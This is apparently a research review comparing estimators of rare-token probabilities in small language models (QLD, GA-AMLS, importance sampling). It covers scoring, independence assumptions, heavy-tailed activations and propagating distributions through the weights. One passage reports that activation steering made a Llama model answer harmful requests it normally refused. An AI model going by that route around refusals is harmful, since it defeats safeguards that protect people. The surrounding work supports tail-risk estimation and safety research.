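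It would also be easy to avoid most of the penalty. Someone who gets a zero from importance sampling knows that the search failed, so they could replace every estimate below $10^{-7}$ with $10^{-7}$. All targets in the benchmark lie between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, so this is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, and the penalty is at most about 16 at $\alpha = 1.5$. Unless the sampling methods also produced many large overestimates, their averages would then be well below QLD's. This uses knowledge of the benchmark's range, which a real user might not have, but not the true probability of any token.

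### Uniform errors and calibration

Raw scoring also shows that QLD's estimates tend to be much too high, a weakness that calibration had hidden. At $\alpha = 2$, the SPB loss is nearly identical to the Itakura–Saito loss for nonzero estimates, so QLD's raw scores can be compared with its calibrated ones. In 16 of the 24 settings, QLD's raw loss was between 3.1 and 6.2. An estimator that is about 400 times too high on every token gets a loss of 5. After calibration, in 2024, QLD's average loss was about 2, even with the bug.

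The raw scores are worse than that of the best constant estimate, which is about 2.5. The gap is larger at $\alpha = 1.5$, where guessing $10^{-7}$ for every target without running the model would give a loss of at most about 16 on any target, compared with QLD's average of at least 47. That QLD scored better than importance sampling in 2026 therefore doesn't show that its estimates were accurate. They were wrong by a large factor, but in a direction that the loss penalizes far less than an estimate of zero at both values of $\alpha$.

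QLD must also have badly underestimated at least one token's probability in seven settings, because its average loss at $\alpha = 2$ exceeded 20 in each. Overestimates alone cannot produce an average that high, since even an estimate of 1 for a target with $p = 10^{-9}$ gives a loss of only 19.7. For the two-layer model on hexadecimal digits, QLD's average loss reached 14,600.

Whether calibrated scores are a fair measure of QLD depends on where the calibration constants come from. If QLD's estimates are always about 400 times too high, a user can divide them by 400, but only after learning that number. The 2024 procedure took its constants from tokens as rare as the target. A user could instead measure the bias on more common tokens, as with GLD, but neither benchmark tested this for QLD, and it would work only if the bias changed predictably with rarity.

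The two scoring procedures measure different things, and neither establishes which method is better in general. With calibration, the sampling methods' estimates of zero hurt their scores little, and QLD's bias has almost no effect on its score. The comparison then mainly measures how well each method's estimates track the differences between tokens, and importance sampling tracks them better. Without calibration, the result depends mostly on how heavily one penalizes an estimate of zero relative to one that is several hundred times too high.

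For measuring a probability, an estimate of zero is easier to repair than a bias of several hundred, because the zero is obvious and the bias shows up only when the estimate is checked against the true value. For training, the comparison is less favorable to importance sampling. A floor such as $10^{-7}$ stays the same whatever the model does, so it gives gradient descent nothing to reduce. A biased estimate that rises and falls with $p$ could still be useful if a smooth approximation replaced QLD's count. Neither paper trained a model against its estimates, so there is no evidence yet on whether QLD's estimates follow $p$ closely enough for that.

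## Why uncorrelated activation components are not independent

QLD gets from whitened activations to a probability in three steps:

1. Whitening removes all correlation between $a$, the activation's position along $d$, and the components of the remainder $b$.
2. Because $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, QLD treats them as independent.
3. If they are independent, an $a$ from one input and a $b$ from another form an activation with the same distribution as a real one, so the share of recombined samples in the acceptance region estimates $p$.

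Recombining the parts is valid if they are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Independence means that the distribution of $b$ is the same for every value of $a$. If the two are merely uncorrelated, $b$ has no linear trend as $a$ increases, but its spread can still depend on $a$.

For jointly Gaussian activations, the two properties coincide. The density of a whitened Gaussian vector depends only on its length, and $\lVert u \rVert^2 = a^2 + \lVert b \rVert^2$, so the density splits into one factor for each part:

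$$e^{-\lVert u \rVert^2/2} = e^{-a^2/2} \cdot e^{-\lVert b \rVert^2/2}.$$

Uncorrelated components can be dependent even if each one is Gaussian. If $a$ is a standard Gaussian and $b$ is set to $a$ or $-a$ by a fair coin flip, both are Gaussian and they are uncorrelated, but they always have the same absolute value.

Applying QLD to many targets comes close to assuming that activations are Gaussian. Each target has its own direction $d$, and QLD assumes that the activation's component $a$ along $d$ is independent of the rest of the activation. If this holds exactly for two targets whose directions are neither parallel nor perpendicular, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem implies that $a$ is Gaussian for both. Hilton reports that a Gaussian did not capture the tails of the logits, so exact independence probably fails for most targets.

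Whitening is one way to revise a presumption of independence after finding a connection, but a single revision can leave most of the error in place. Wu gives the example of counting valid Sudoku grids, in which every row, column and 3×3 box must contain each digit once. Treating all 27 constraints as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 grids. Satisfying the boxes first, and presuming independence only for the rows and columns, raises the estimate to about 15,000. The true number is about $7 \times 10^{21}$.

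### A rival that is high at both extremes

Suppose the target's logit is $a$, a standard Gaussian, and the target has two rivals. One has a constant logit of 3, and the other has the logit

$$b = a^2 - 1.$$

The covariance of $a$ and $b$ is $\mathbb{E}[a^3] - \mathbb{E}[a] = 0$. The second rival's logit is high both when $a$ is very positive and when it is very negative, so there is no linear trend, even though $a$ completely determines $b$.

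The model outputs the target when $a > 3$ and $b < a$. The true probability of this is zero, because $b$ is 8 when $a$ is 3 and grows faster than $a$ from there.

QLD would nevertheless return about $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$. It would split along $a$, because the shortest accepting vector points in that direction. An $a$ above 3 occurs on 0.135% of inputs, and QLD pairs each one with values of $b$ from all the other inputs, about 96% of which are low enough. A batch of 65,536 inputs contains about 88 values of $a$ above 3, so the wrong estimate would vary by only about 10% between batches.

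### A scale shared by both parts

Dependence can also make the estimate too low. Let $a$ and $b$ be two numbers that are independent standard Gaussians on 99% of inputs. On the other 1%, both are three times as large. They are still uncorrelated, because the sign of one says nothing about the sign of the other. Suppose the model outputs the target when

$$\frac{a + b}{\sqrt 2} > 10.$$

On an ordinary input, this would take ten standard deviations, which practically never happens. On an input with the larger scale, it takes only 3.33, which has a probability of $4.3 \times 10^{-4}$. The true probability is therefore about $4.3 \times 10^{-6}$.

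Recombination usually separates large values of $a$ from large values of $b$. Only one pair in 10,000 has the larger scale in both parts, and these pairs contribute $4.3 \times 10^{-8}$. About 2% of pairs have it in only one part, and they contribute another $7.7 \times 10^{-8}$. The total is $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, about 36 times too low.

QLD's own rule would split this example along the diagonal, the direction of the shortest accepting vector, rather than into $a$ and $b$. The position along the diagonal would then determine the output by itself, so QLD would do no better than counting. This split would remove the bias, but most batches would give an estimate of zero.

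With a different acceptance region, the same shared scale makes QLD's estimate too high, this time along the direction that QLD would choose. Suppose the remainder $b$ has many components, all sharing the scale of $a$, and the model outputs the target when $a > 6$ and each of 20 particular components of $b$ is below 3. Nearly every input with such a high $a$ has the larger scale, so its remainder is also unusually spread out. For these inputs, each component has an 84% chance of being below 3, and all 20 have only a 3.2% chance. But QLD takes its remainders from all inputs, and about 96% of those have all 20 components below 3.

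| Conditions on $b$ | True $p$ | QLD's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $7.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 30 times too high |
| 40 | $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | over 900 times too high |

Adding 20 more conditions makes the target about 30 times rarer but hardly changes the estimate.

### Only dependence in the acceptance region counts

Wu asks only that $a$ and $b$ be approximately independent. At these probabilities, the approximation has to be good in a very particular place. Let $f(a, b)$ be the joint density of the two parts, let $f_a$ and $f_b$ be their separate densities, and let $\hat p_\infty$ be the value that QLD approaches as the sample grows. Then

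$$\frac{p}{\hat p_\infty} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(a,b)}{f_a(a)\,f_b(b)}\right],$$

where the average runs over the recombined samples that fall in the acceptance region. The ratio inside the brackets compares how often a combination really occurs with how often it would occur under independence. If accepted combinations really occur a hundredth as often as independence implies, QLD's estimate is 100 times too high, however well the assumption holds elsewhere.

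Correlation is a poor guide to this ratio because it averages over all inputs. Suppose $a$ and some component of $b$ are both 5 on one input in ten million. Those inputs add about $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ to the correlation. With 65,536 samples, the random error in a measured correlation is about 0.004, more than a thousand times larger. A dependence strong enough to determine how often the model outputs the target can therefore be undetectable in the covariance matrix that QLD uses.

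### Signs of bias in the benchmark models

With far more than 65,536 samples, QLD's accuracy leveled off below that of the importance sampling methods. A badly chosen direction would have slowed the improvement but not stopped it, so the plateau points to dependence between $a$ and $b$. If Wu and Hilton applied their usual calibration fit here, it would have removed any bias shared by all tokens, so the remaining error was probably bias that varies by token.

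QLD's uncalibrated estimates tended to be too high, and Parulekar and Liu found that they were most inflated for the rarest tokens. Too few samples would normally produce the opposite pattern, with estimates that are zero or too low for most tokens and far too high for a few.

Noise in the reference probabilities can explain only a small part of the overestimation. For a token measured at $10^{-9}$, the true probability could easily be twice as high, which would make an accurate estimate look twice as high as it should be. Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparison without tokens that had appeared fewer than 50 times. Their estimator, which overestimates less, still did better than QLD when they used symmetric penalties and gave rarer tokens more weight.

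They also ran QLD five times on each of 264 targets. The median standard deviation of $\log_{10} \hat p$ across runs was at most 0.04 in every setting, or about 10% of the estimate. Errors varied far more than that between tokens, so rerunning QLD would not have fixed them.

This stability may be weaker evidence about the effect of drawing new inputs. According to Parulekar and Liu, both estimators in this test reused cached activations. If all five runs used the same ones, only the random search for the direction $d$ changed between runs. With fresh inputs, and a target that needs one condition on $a$ and another on $b$, a spread of 0.04 would require an estimate of at least $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$, which is above every true probability in the benchmark. So the runs shared their inputs, many of the estimates were too high, or both. The plateau is better evidence of bias because it comes from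 larger samples.

### What could make the estimates too high

One possible explanation is a rival whose logit rises with the target's, though QLD already accounts for the simplest case, where the rival's logit rises in proportion to $a$. When QLD moves an activation along $d$, rival $k$'s logit changes by $w_k \cdot Ad$ for each unit of $a$. This is the covariance between the rival's logit and $a$, and because $a$ has a variance of one, it is also the slope of the best linear fit of that logit against $a$. A rival that rises in proportion to $a$ therefore also rises in the recombined samples.

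The estimate is too high if the rival's logit rises faster at extreme values of $a$ than its slope on ordinary inputs suggests. Suppose the target is *oak* and the rival is *tree*. On most text, their logits may be only weakly correlated. A rare passage about woodland could give *oak* a very high logit and *tree* an even higher one, so that the model outputs *tree*. The extra rise in *tree* is part of the remainder $b$. QLD would combine the high $a$ from this passage with the $b$ from an unrelated passage, where *tree* gets no such boost, and could count the result as an output of *oak*.

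Another possible explanation is a shared scale, which would account for why the overestimates are largest for the rarest tokens, at least if those tokens are rare because their logits must exceed many others at once. In the example with 20 and 40 conditions, the true probability fell with each added condition while the estimate stayed almost constant. Both explanations are hypotheses that neither the 2024 nor the 2026 paper tests directly.

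One could test whether the usual remainders are representative without any inputs that produce the target. The test would take the 0.1% of inputs with the highest $a$, recombine parts only within that group, and multiply the accepted fraction by 0.001. This works if every $a$ high enough to produce the target lies within the group. Each high value of $a$ would then be combined with remainders from other inputs with high $a$, so a large drop in the estimate would show that the usual remainders are unrepresentative. In the example with 20 conditions, this would reduce the expected overestimate from a factor of 30 to a factor of about 2. The estimate would have more variance, since the group would contain only about 66 of the 65,536 inputs.

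### The final LayerNorm

LayerNorm also creates a dependence between $a$ and $b$, and this one is certain to exist. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Leaving aside learned rescaling, which can be merged into the unembedding matrix, every output with 512 entries has a squared length of 512, so all the activations lie on a sphere with a radius of about 22.6.

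Whether this affects QLD depends on whether it uses the activation from before or after LayerNorm. The published descriptions and code fit the vector after LayerNorm, because the logits are not a linear function of the vector before it. Wu's algorithm multiplies the recorded activation directly by the unembedding matrix, and the Alignment Research Center describes it as the activation "right before unembedding". The acceptance test that Parulekar and Liu corrected in the public code also consists of linear inequalities.

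For a given remainder $b$, the possible activations lie on a line, and a line meets a sphere at no more than two points. Knowing $b$ exactly would narrow $a$ down to at most two values, so $a$ and $b$ cannot be independent. For the same reason, almost none of the 4.3 billion recombined samples has the length of a real activation.

The wrong length is mostly harmless by itself. If we ignore any learned bias terms, doubling an activation doubles all its logits, so the same token still has the highest logit. Rescaling every recombined sample back onto the sphere would therefore not change the estimate.

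A real activation with a large $a$ has less length left for the remainder. Suppose the mean activation is close to zero, the part measured by $a$ is perpendicular to the remainder in the model's own coordinates, and one unit of $a$ corresponds to a length of 1 there. An $a$ of 6 then uses up 36 of the 512 units of squared length, and the remainder is about 3.5% shorter than usual. If one unit of $a$ corresponds to a length of 3, the same $a$ uses up 324 units, and the remainder is about 39% shorter.

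A shorter remainder usually makes it easier for the target to win, because the rivals' advantages over it are smaller. QLD pairs the high $a$ with remainders of the usual length, so this effect would tend to make its estimates too low. The length constraint therefore probably didn't cause the overestimation that Parulekar and Liu found, and some other dependence would have to outweigh it.

The constraint also limits the shared-scale explanation. If the mean activation were zero, an activation's components could not all grow together, because LayerNorm would divide out the common factor. A few components could still grow together if the rest shrank. If the mean were far from zero, the size of the whole deviation from the mean could also vary while the activation stayed on the sphere.

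Avoiding this constraint is why Parulekar and Liu's own estimator uses activations from before LayerNorm, where a sampled vector can have any length.

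## Heavy tails in activations and sampling from a fitted distribution

Parulekar and Liu's estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations and estimates how much of its probability lies in the acceptance region. QLD, by contrast, rearranges parts of observed activations. Because GA-AMLS's distribution has an explicit formula, researchers can adjust its tails and see how the estimates change.

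### Reaching a rare event in stages

Even with a formula for the distribution, the target's probability is hard to compute. Nobody can integrate the formula exactly over a region with tens of thousands of sides in 512 dimensions. Sampling from the distribution has the same drawback as sampling inputs, because an event with probability $10^{-9}$ takes about a billion draws to appear once.

Multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951, breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. Let $s(u)$ be the target's logit margin at the whitened activation $u$, and choose rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$. Then

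$$\Pr[s \geq 0] = \Pr[s \geq L_1] \cdot \prod_{k=2}^{K} \Pr[s \geq L_k \mid s \geq L_{k-1}].$$

If the levels are close together, a modest sample is enough to estimate each factor. GA-AMLS places each level so that about 40% of the current samples lie above it. After 22 levels, the product of the factors is $0.4^{22} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-9}$. If 57% of the samples in the next round have a positive margin, the estimate is $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$. A target with a probability of $10^{-5}$ takes 13 rounds instead of 23.

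GA-AMLS uses 2,000 samples per round. If they were independent, the estimate after 23 rounds would have a standard error of about 13%. Sampling directly from the same distribution would take about 60 billion draws to reach the same standard error.

*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) names two practical difficulties: choosing the levels and estimating the conditional probabilities efficiently. Adaptive versions choose the levels as they run. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applied splitting to image classifiers by gradually altering the input. Text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be altered gradually, so Parulekar and Liu alter the activation instead.

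### The algorithm

1. Run the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs, record each activation just before the final LayerNorm, and whiten the activations.
2. Treat the 512 whitened coordinates as independent Student-t variables with five degrees of freedom:
$$\pi(u) = \prod_{j=1}^{512} t_5(u_j).$$
3. Pick 2,000 of the real whitened activations as starting points.
4. Compute the margin at each point by undoing the whitening and applying LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix.
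5. Set the next level to the 60th percentile of these margins, or to zero if the percentile is positive. Record the fraction of points at or above the level.
6. Discard the points below the level and copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 points again.
7. Move every point by 900 small random steps without letting it drop below the level.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 until the level reaches zero. The product of the recorded fractions is $\hat p$.

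The moves in step 7 are necessary because copying leaves many identical points. They spread the copies out until the population resembles a fresh sample from the part of $\pi$ above the current level. Each step proposes

$$u' = u + h\,\nabla \log \pi(u) + \sqrt{2h}\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise and $h$ is the step size. The algorithm rejects $u'$ if its margin is below the level. Otherwise it accepts $u'$ with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, the points follow $\pi$ above that level. This is the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. GA-AMLS adjusts $h$ during the first 126 steps of each round, aiming to accept 57% of proposals, the rate that theory recommends in high dimensions.

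The gradient in this formula comes from the fitted distribution and does not depend on the target. It pulls each point back towards the mean, where $\pi$ is denser, so the population approaches the acceptance region only because step 6 discards the points with low margins. The gradient still helps, because in tuning the median loss was 2.1 times as high without it, even with twice as many steps.

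Heavy tails weaken the pull toward the mean. At a distance of 10 from the mean along one coordinate, the gradient of the log density has magnitude 10 for a standard Gaussian but only 0.57 for a Student-t with five degrees of freedom. Points can therefore stay at extreme values that would be practically impossible under a Gaussian.

### Changing the tails

Parulekar and Liu tested the Student-t assumption by varying its degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails, and infinitely many give a Gaussian. They took 12 target tokens from each of three input distributions on the two-layer model, ran GA-AMLS once per token, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. The table shows the results for random hexadecimal digits, along with the standard deviation of each coordinate under the formula in the published pseudocode.

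| Degrees of freedom | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low | Standard deviation of each coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% (0 of 12) | 1.73 |
| 5 | 8% (1 of 12) | 1.29 |
| 10 | 50% (6 of 12) | 1.12 |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 92% (11 of 12) | 1.00 |

On the other two distributions, English words and Python tokens followed by a colon, the choice made little difference.

Twelve tokens is a small sample, but a change from 11 failures to one is far too large to be chance. Gaussian versions also did worse in a broader comparison, where Parulekar and Liu tuned their method on more common tokens. Their median loss was 5.1 times that of matching Student-t versions. A Gaussian fit to these activations therefore tends to greatly underestimate the probability of rare outputs, at least on some inputs.

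The test counts only severe underestimates, so any change that raises the estimates improves the result, even if it raises them far too much. An improvement therefore does not prove that the activations have Student-t tails with three degrees of freedom.

Whitened activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, but a Student-t distribution with a scale of 1 is wider than that, as the last column shows. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, lowering the degrees of freedom therefore widened the middle of the distribution as well as making the tails heavier. Suppose the model produces the target only when a Gaussian activation lies at least six standard deviations from the mean in a particular direction, which happens with probability $10^{-9}$. Widening the Gaussian by a factor of 1.29 raises that probability to $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$, or 1,700 times higher, even though the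 tail keeps its Gaussian shape. Testing a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.29 as a control would show how much of the improvement comes from the width alone.

### Independent tails and a shared tail

A product of 512 independent Student-t distributions has heavy tails along the coordinate axes but not in most other directions. Under $\pi$, a single coordinate exceeds 6 with probability about $9 \times 10^{-4}$, while the projection onto a direction that mixes all 512 coordinates equally does so with probability only about $2 \times 10^{-6}$. Independent coordinates rarely take extreme values together, so their average is close to Gaussian.

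As a result, the estimate depends on the choice of whitening matrix, whereas QLD's estimate does not. A different matrix would rotate the coordinates and change which directions have heavy tails, so two valid matrices can give different estimates for the same token.

The multivariate Student-t distribution avoids this problem. To sample from it, one draws a Gaussian vector and divides all its coordinates by the same random number. When that number is small, all the coordinates become large together, as they would under the shared scale that could bias QLD. The tail is then equally heavy in every direction, and the probability of exceeding 6 in any given direction is $9 \times 10^{-4}$.

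Parulekar and Liu tried this version with five degrees of freedom on the same tokens. The share of severe underestimates fell from 8% to 0% on hexadecimal inputs and stayed at 0% on the other two distributions. One would expect this improvement if large coordinates tend to occur together, but it comes from only one token out of 12. If 10% of tokens still failed, a sample of 12 would contain no failures 28% of the time.

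Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that GA-AMLS also makes an independence assumption. In one respect, this assumption is stronger than QLD's. GA-AMLS treats all 512 coordinates as independent of one another, whereas QLD treats one direction as independent of the rest and preserves every dependence among the other 511. The advantage of GA-AMLS is that its assumption appears in a formula that researchers can replace, as in the shared-tail test.

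### Poor fit or poor sampling

The severe underestimates could also come from the sampler. If 900 steps were too few, the copies would stay close to their parents, and the estimate could be wrong even if the distribution were fitted perfectly. For several reasons, Parulekar and Liu attribute the underestimates to the fit instead.

The sampler accepted close to 57% of its proposals, as intended, even in runs that ended with severe underestimates. In the runs examined, a point's margin became nearly unrelated to its earlier value after roughly 9 to 13 steps. The steps that remain after each round's adjustment period are enough for this to happen about 60 to 85 times.

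Repeated runs gave similar estimates. Across five runs per token, the median standard deviation of $\log_{10}\hat p$ was at most 0.10 in every setting, or about 25% of the estimate. This is up to about twice the 13% expected from 2,000 independent samples per round. Errors varied much more between tokens, and run-to-run variation accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance.

These checks would miss some problems. Points could move quickly between high and low margins without ever reaching another part of the region above the level, and repeated runs could all miss the same part. Parulekar and Liu present the acceptance rates and margins only as a check for obvious failures. The tail experiments are more persuasive, because the same type of sampler stopped producing severe underestimates when the fitted distribution changed. They still don't fully separate the two explanations, since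 heavier tails also weaken the pull towards the mean, which changes how the points move.

### Outlier dimensions and heavy tails in larger models

Research on larger language models also gives reason to doubt that activations are Gaussian. Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Students*, wanted to store weights and activations in four bits each, which works best if the number format matches the distribution of the values. They profiled 30 neural networks and found that a Student-t distribution fitted the activations better than a Gaussian for all 12 language models in their main comparison. The fitted distributions had between 1.7 and 7.8 degrees of freedom on average. They settled on five as the most common value, which GA-AMLS also uses.

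The match is weaker support for GA-AMLS than it seems. Dotzel and colleagues fitted one distribution per layer, which pools dimensions with very different spreads, and pooling can create heavy tails by itself. Suppose five of 512 Gaussian dimensions have a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have 1. The pooled values exceed five times their overall standard deviation about 8,000 times as often as values from a single Gaussian would. Whitening removes this kind of heavy tail because it gives every direction the same variance.

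*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one kind of unusually large activation, in which individual values are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was around 2,600 and the median was 0.2. These values occur in a few fixed dimensions, mostly at the first token and at punctuation marks, and vary by only about 5% of their size. Replacing them with their averages did not harm the model. They also shrink in the last few layers, so they are unlikely to explain heavy tails in the final activation.

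*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to a single number in the input to one layer. When that number passes a threshold, the layer's output contains massive activations. A threshold like this could split an activation's values into two clusters, which neither a Gaussian nor a Student-t would describe well. If only rare inputs passed the threshold, an ordinary sample might contain just one of the clusters.

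*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) describes outlier dimensions that are more relevant because they occur in the last layer. These dimensions have extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Each of the eight models had between 4 and 38 of them, out of several thousand dimensions. In five of the models, they raised the logits of very common tokens such as *the*. In Pythia-12B, 36 outlier dimensions added about as much to these logits as the other 5,084 dimensions together. Setting the 36 outlier dimensions to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 43% to 34% and increased the number of different tokens it predicted from about 7,500 to 11,100.

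A rare target in such a model would have to outscore the common tokens that the outlier dimensions favor on most inputs. Macocco and colleagues found that the remaining dimensions can outweigh this advantage when a common token would be wrong. The outlier dimensions and the rest may therefore depend on each other in ways that affect rare outputs, and whitening removes only linear dependence.

The few high-variance dimensions in the small benchmark models are a good reason to whiten the activations, but we can learn little from them about the tails after whitening. The best evidence on those tails is still the experiment with 12 tokens per input distribution.

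### Accuracy compared with QLD

Whether GA-AMLS is more accurate than QLD depends on how heavily the score penalizes underestimates. The score is the SPB loss, and lower is better. It penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally at $\alpha = 1.5$, and underestimates more at $\alpha = 2$.

| Method | 1 layer, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 2 layers, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 4 layers, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 1 layer, $\alpha = 2$ | 2 layers, $\alpha = 2$ | 4 layers, $\alpha = 2$ |
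|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |

At $\alpha = 1.5$, GA-AMLS had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. The near tie on the two-layer model is due to hexadecimal inputs, where the loss was 273 for GA-AMLS and 66 for QLD. Averaged over the other seven distributions, the loss was 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. At $\alpha = 2$, QLD had the lower loss in all 24 combinations, because its errors are mostly overestimates.

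Like QLD's, GA-AMLS's averages at $\alpha = 1.5$ are all above 16, roughly the most that a constant guess of $10^{-7}$ could cost.

GA-AMLS has the clearest advantage on the rarest tokens. The next table groups tokens by their measured probability and again uses $\alpha = 1.5$. Each cell gives the GA-AMLS loss, then the QLD loss.

| Measured probability | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
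| $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | 18 / 139 | 18 / 108 | 19 / 95 |
| $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 19 / 96 | 17 / 76 | 16 / 72 |
| $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ | 16 / 73 | 21 / 51 | 12 / 45 |
| $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 21 / 34 | 28 / 36 | 20 / 33 |
| Above $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 13 / 14 | 89 / 15 | 31 / 10 |

The scoring rule exaggerates this pattern, because its cap on the penalty for underestimates is lowest for rare tokens. For a target with $p = 2 \times 10^{-9}$, the penalty is only about 44 for an estimate of zero, but about 196 for an estimate 10,000 times too high. A collapse in GA-AMLS's estimate on such a token therefore hardly affects its score. At $p = 5 \times 10^{-6}$, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 2,400. The two-layer model had 516 tokens in the most common group, and about 20 collapses among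 them would be enough to produce the loss of 89.

GA-AMLS also did better than QLD on all three models under squared error on the logarithm of the probability, which does not limit the penalty for underestimates. Its advantage is therefore not just a result of the SPB loss, but it does depend on including very rare tokens. Without tokens that appeared fewer than 50 times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, GA-AMLS's average loss on the two-layer model is 51, compared with 31 for QLD.

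GA-AMLS's estimates are centered closer to the true values than QLD's, but its errors vary more from token to token. Across settings, the standard deviation of the error in $\log_{10}\hat p$ across tokens ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 for GA-AMLS and from 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. GA-AMLS's highest figure may be inflated, because in three settings Parulekar and Liu added the eight tokens that GA-AMLS had underestimated most. Even so, guessing the same probability for every token would give a standard deviation of about 1.15 if the true values were evenly spread on a log scale, so in its worst settings GA-AMLS separated rare tokens from less rare ones poorly.

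If users could correct its typical overestimate, QLD might therefore give better estimates than GA-AMLS, whose errors vary too much between tokens to correct with a single factor.

### Computational cost

GA-AMLS took 408 seconds per target on the two-layer model, and QLD took 1.3. For 256 targets, that is about 29 hours compared with less than six minutes, not counting the time to collect the activations that both methods reuse. Most of the computation in GA-AMLS is for margins. At $\hat p = 10^{-9}$, it moves 2,000 points by 900 steps in each of 23 rounds, which requires computing about 41 million margins, each of which involves the logits of the whole vocabulary.

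GA-AMLS also used over 100 times as many arithmetic operations per target as ITGIS, the less compute-intensive of the two importance sampling methods. Wu and Hilton designed the benchmark to compare methods that use similar amounts of compute, so GA-AMLS's scores are not directly comparable with the other methods' scores. With 100 times the compute, importance sampling might have found triggering inputs for many of the tokens on which it returned zero.

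The comparison could change for larger models. Once GA-AMLS has its shared batch of activations, it uses only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix, so adding layers does not increase the compute needed for each margin. Importance sampling has to run the entire model on every input it tries.

### Activations that no input can produce

GA-AMLS samples from a continuous space, but a language model can produce only finitely many points in it, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length allow only finitely many inputs, and each produces one final activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different inputs almost never produce exactly the same final activation. They found no such pair in billions of comparisons across six models.

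In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) studied steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. They proved that the resulting activations almost surely match no prompt, and they call the parts of activation space that no prompt can reach "holes". The same reasoning applies to GA-AMLS, because a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing exactly on a point that a prompt can reach.

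Taken literally, this objection would rule out almost any use of smooth distributions. A bell curve fitted to people's heights gives zero probability to any exact height, but it can still predict the share of people above 1.9 meters. Likewise, GA-AMLS requires only that the fitted distribution give the acceptance region the right total probability. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a reachable activation can come to a steered one, which matters more for estimation than whether the two can match exactly.

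The objection is more serious if much of the acceptance region contains no reachable activations. Suppose a model never outputs a certain token on any input, although some activations would give that token the highest logit. The token's true probability is zero, but GA-AMLS's fitted distribution assigns some probability to the region containing those activations. The benchmark cannot detect this error because it includes only tokens that appeared at least five times in the reference runs. An estimator could assign a probability of $10^{-8}$ to thousands of impossible outputs without affecting its score.

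Parulekar and Liu partly address the gap by fitting the distribution to activations from real inputs, which encourages the samples to stay near activations that the model produces. They still call the gap a fundamental limitation of activation-space methods, including QLD. The fit keeps samples less close than one might hope. Under the formula in the pseudocode, an ordinary sample has a typical length of about 29 in whitened coordinates, compared with 22.6 for real activations. The later rounds then select for samples that are unusual even under the fitted distribution.

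Mishra and colleagues also found that different activations can produce the same behavior. Steering made a small Llama model answer harmful requests that it normally refused. Putting 32 or more examples of such answers in the prompt had a similar effect, but moved the activations further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. GA-AMLS could similarly place its probability in one part of the acceptance region while real inputs reach another, and its estimate would then be right only by coincidence. One could check for this on the more common benchmark tokens by collecting inputs that produce them and comparing the activations from those inputs with GA-AMLS's final samples, but not on tokens too rare to collect any such inputs.

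## Deriving the activation distribution from the weights

GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS all get their information about activations by running the model on ordinary inputs. If a rare combination of features never occurs on those inputs, their estimates of how common it is are only guesses. Wu and Hilton suggest layer-by-layer activation modeling as a next step, which starts from the distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes it, up to the output.

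The weights can contain information about rare events that no practical amount of sampling would reveal. Gabriel Wu's thesis gives the example of a network that computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ for a standard Gaussian $x$. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the output is positive only when $x$ exceeds 10, which has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-24}$. No practical amount of sampling would distinguish this network from one that always outputs zero, but the difference is obvious from the weights.

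Mark Xu's 2024 post for the Alignment Research Center, *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, describes a hypothetical detector that flags an output only if it is too large in 20 directions at once. Suppose we can tell from the weights which feature is responsible for each direction, and each feature is active on one input in 100. The presumption of independence then gives an estimate of $10^{-40}$ for the probability that the detector flags an output.

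### Carrying a Gaussian through the network

The simplest method in Xu's post describes every layer's activations by a Gaussian, which requires only a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

1. Start with the mean and covariance of the inputs.
2. At a linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, replace $\mu$ with $W\mu + b$ and $\Sigma$ with $W \Sigma W^\top$. This step is exact.
3. At a nonlinear layer, calculate the mean and covariance of the output, then treat the output as a Gaussian with those values.
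4. Continue to the last layer and calculate the event's probability under the final Gaussian.

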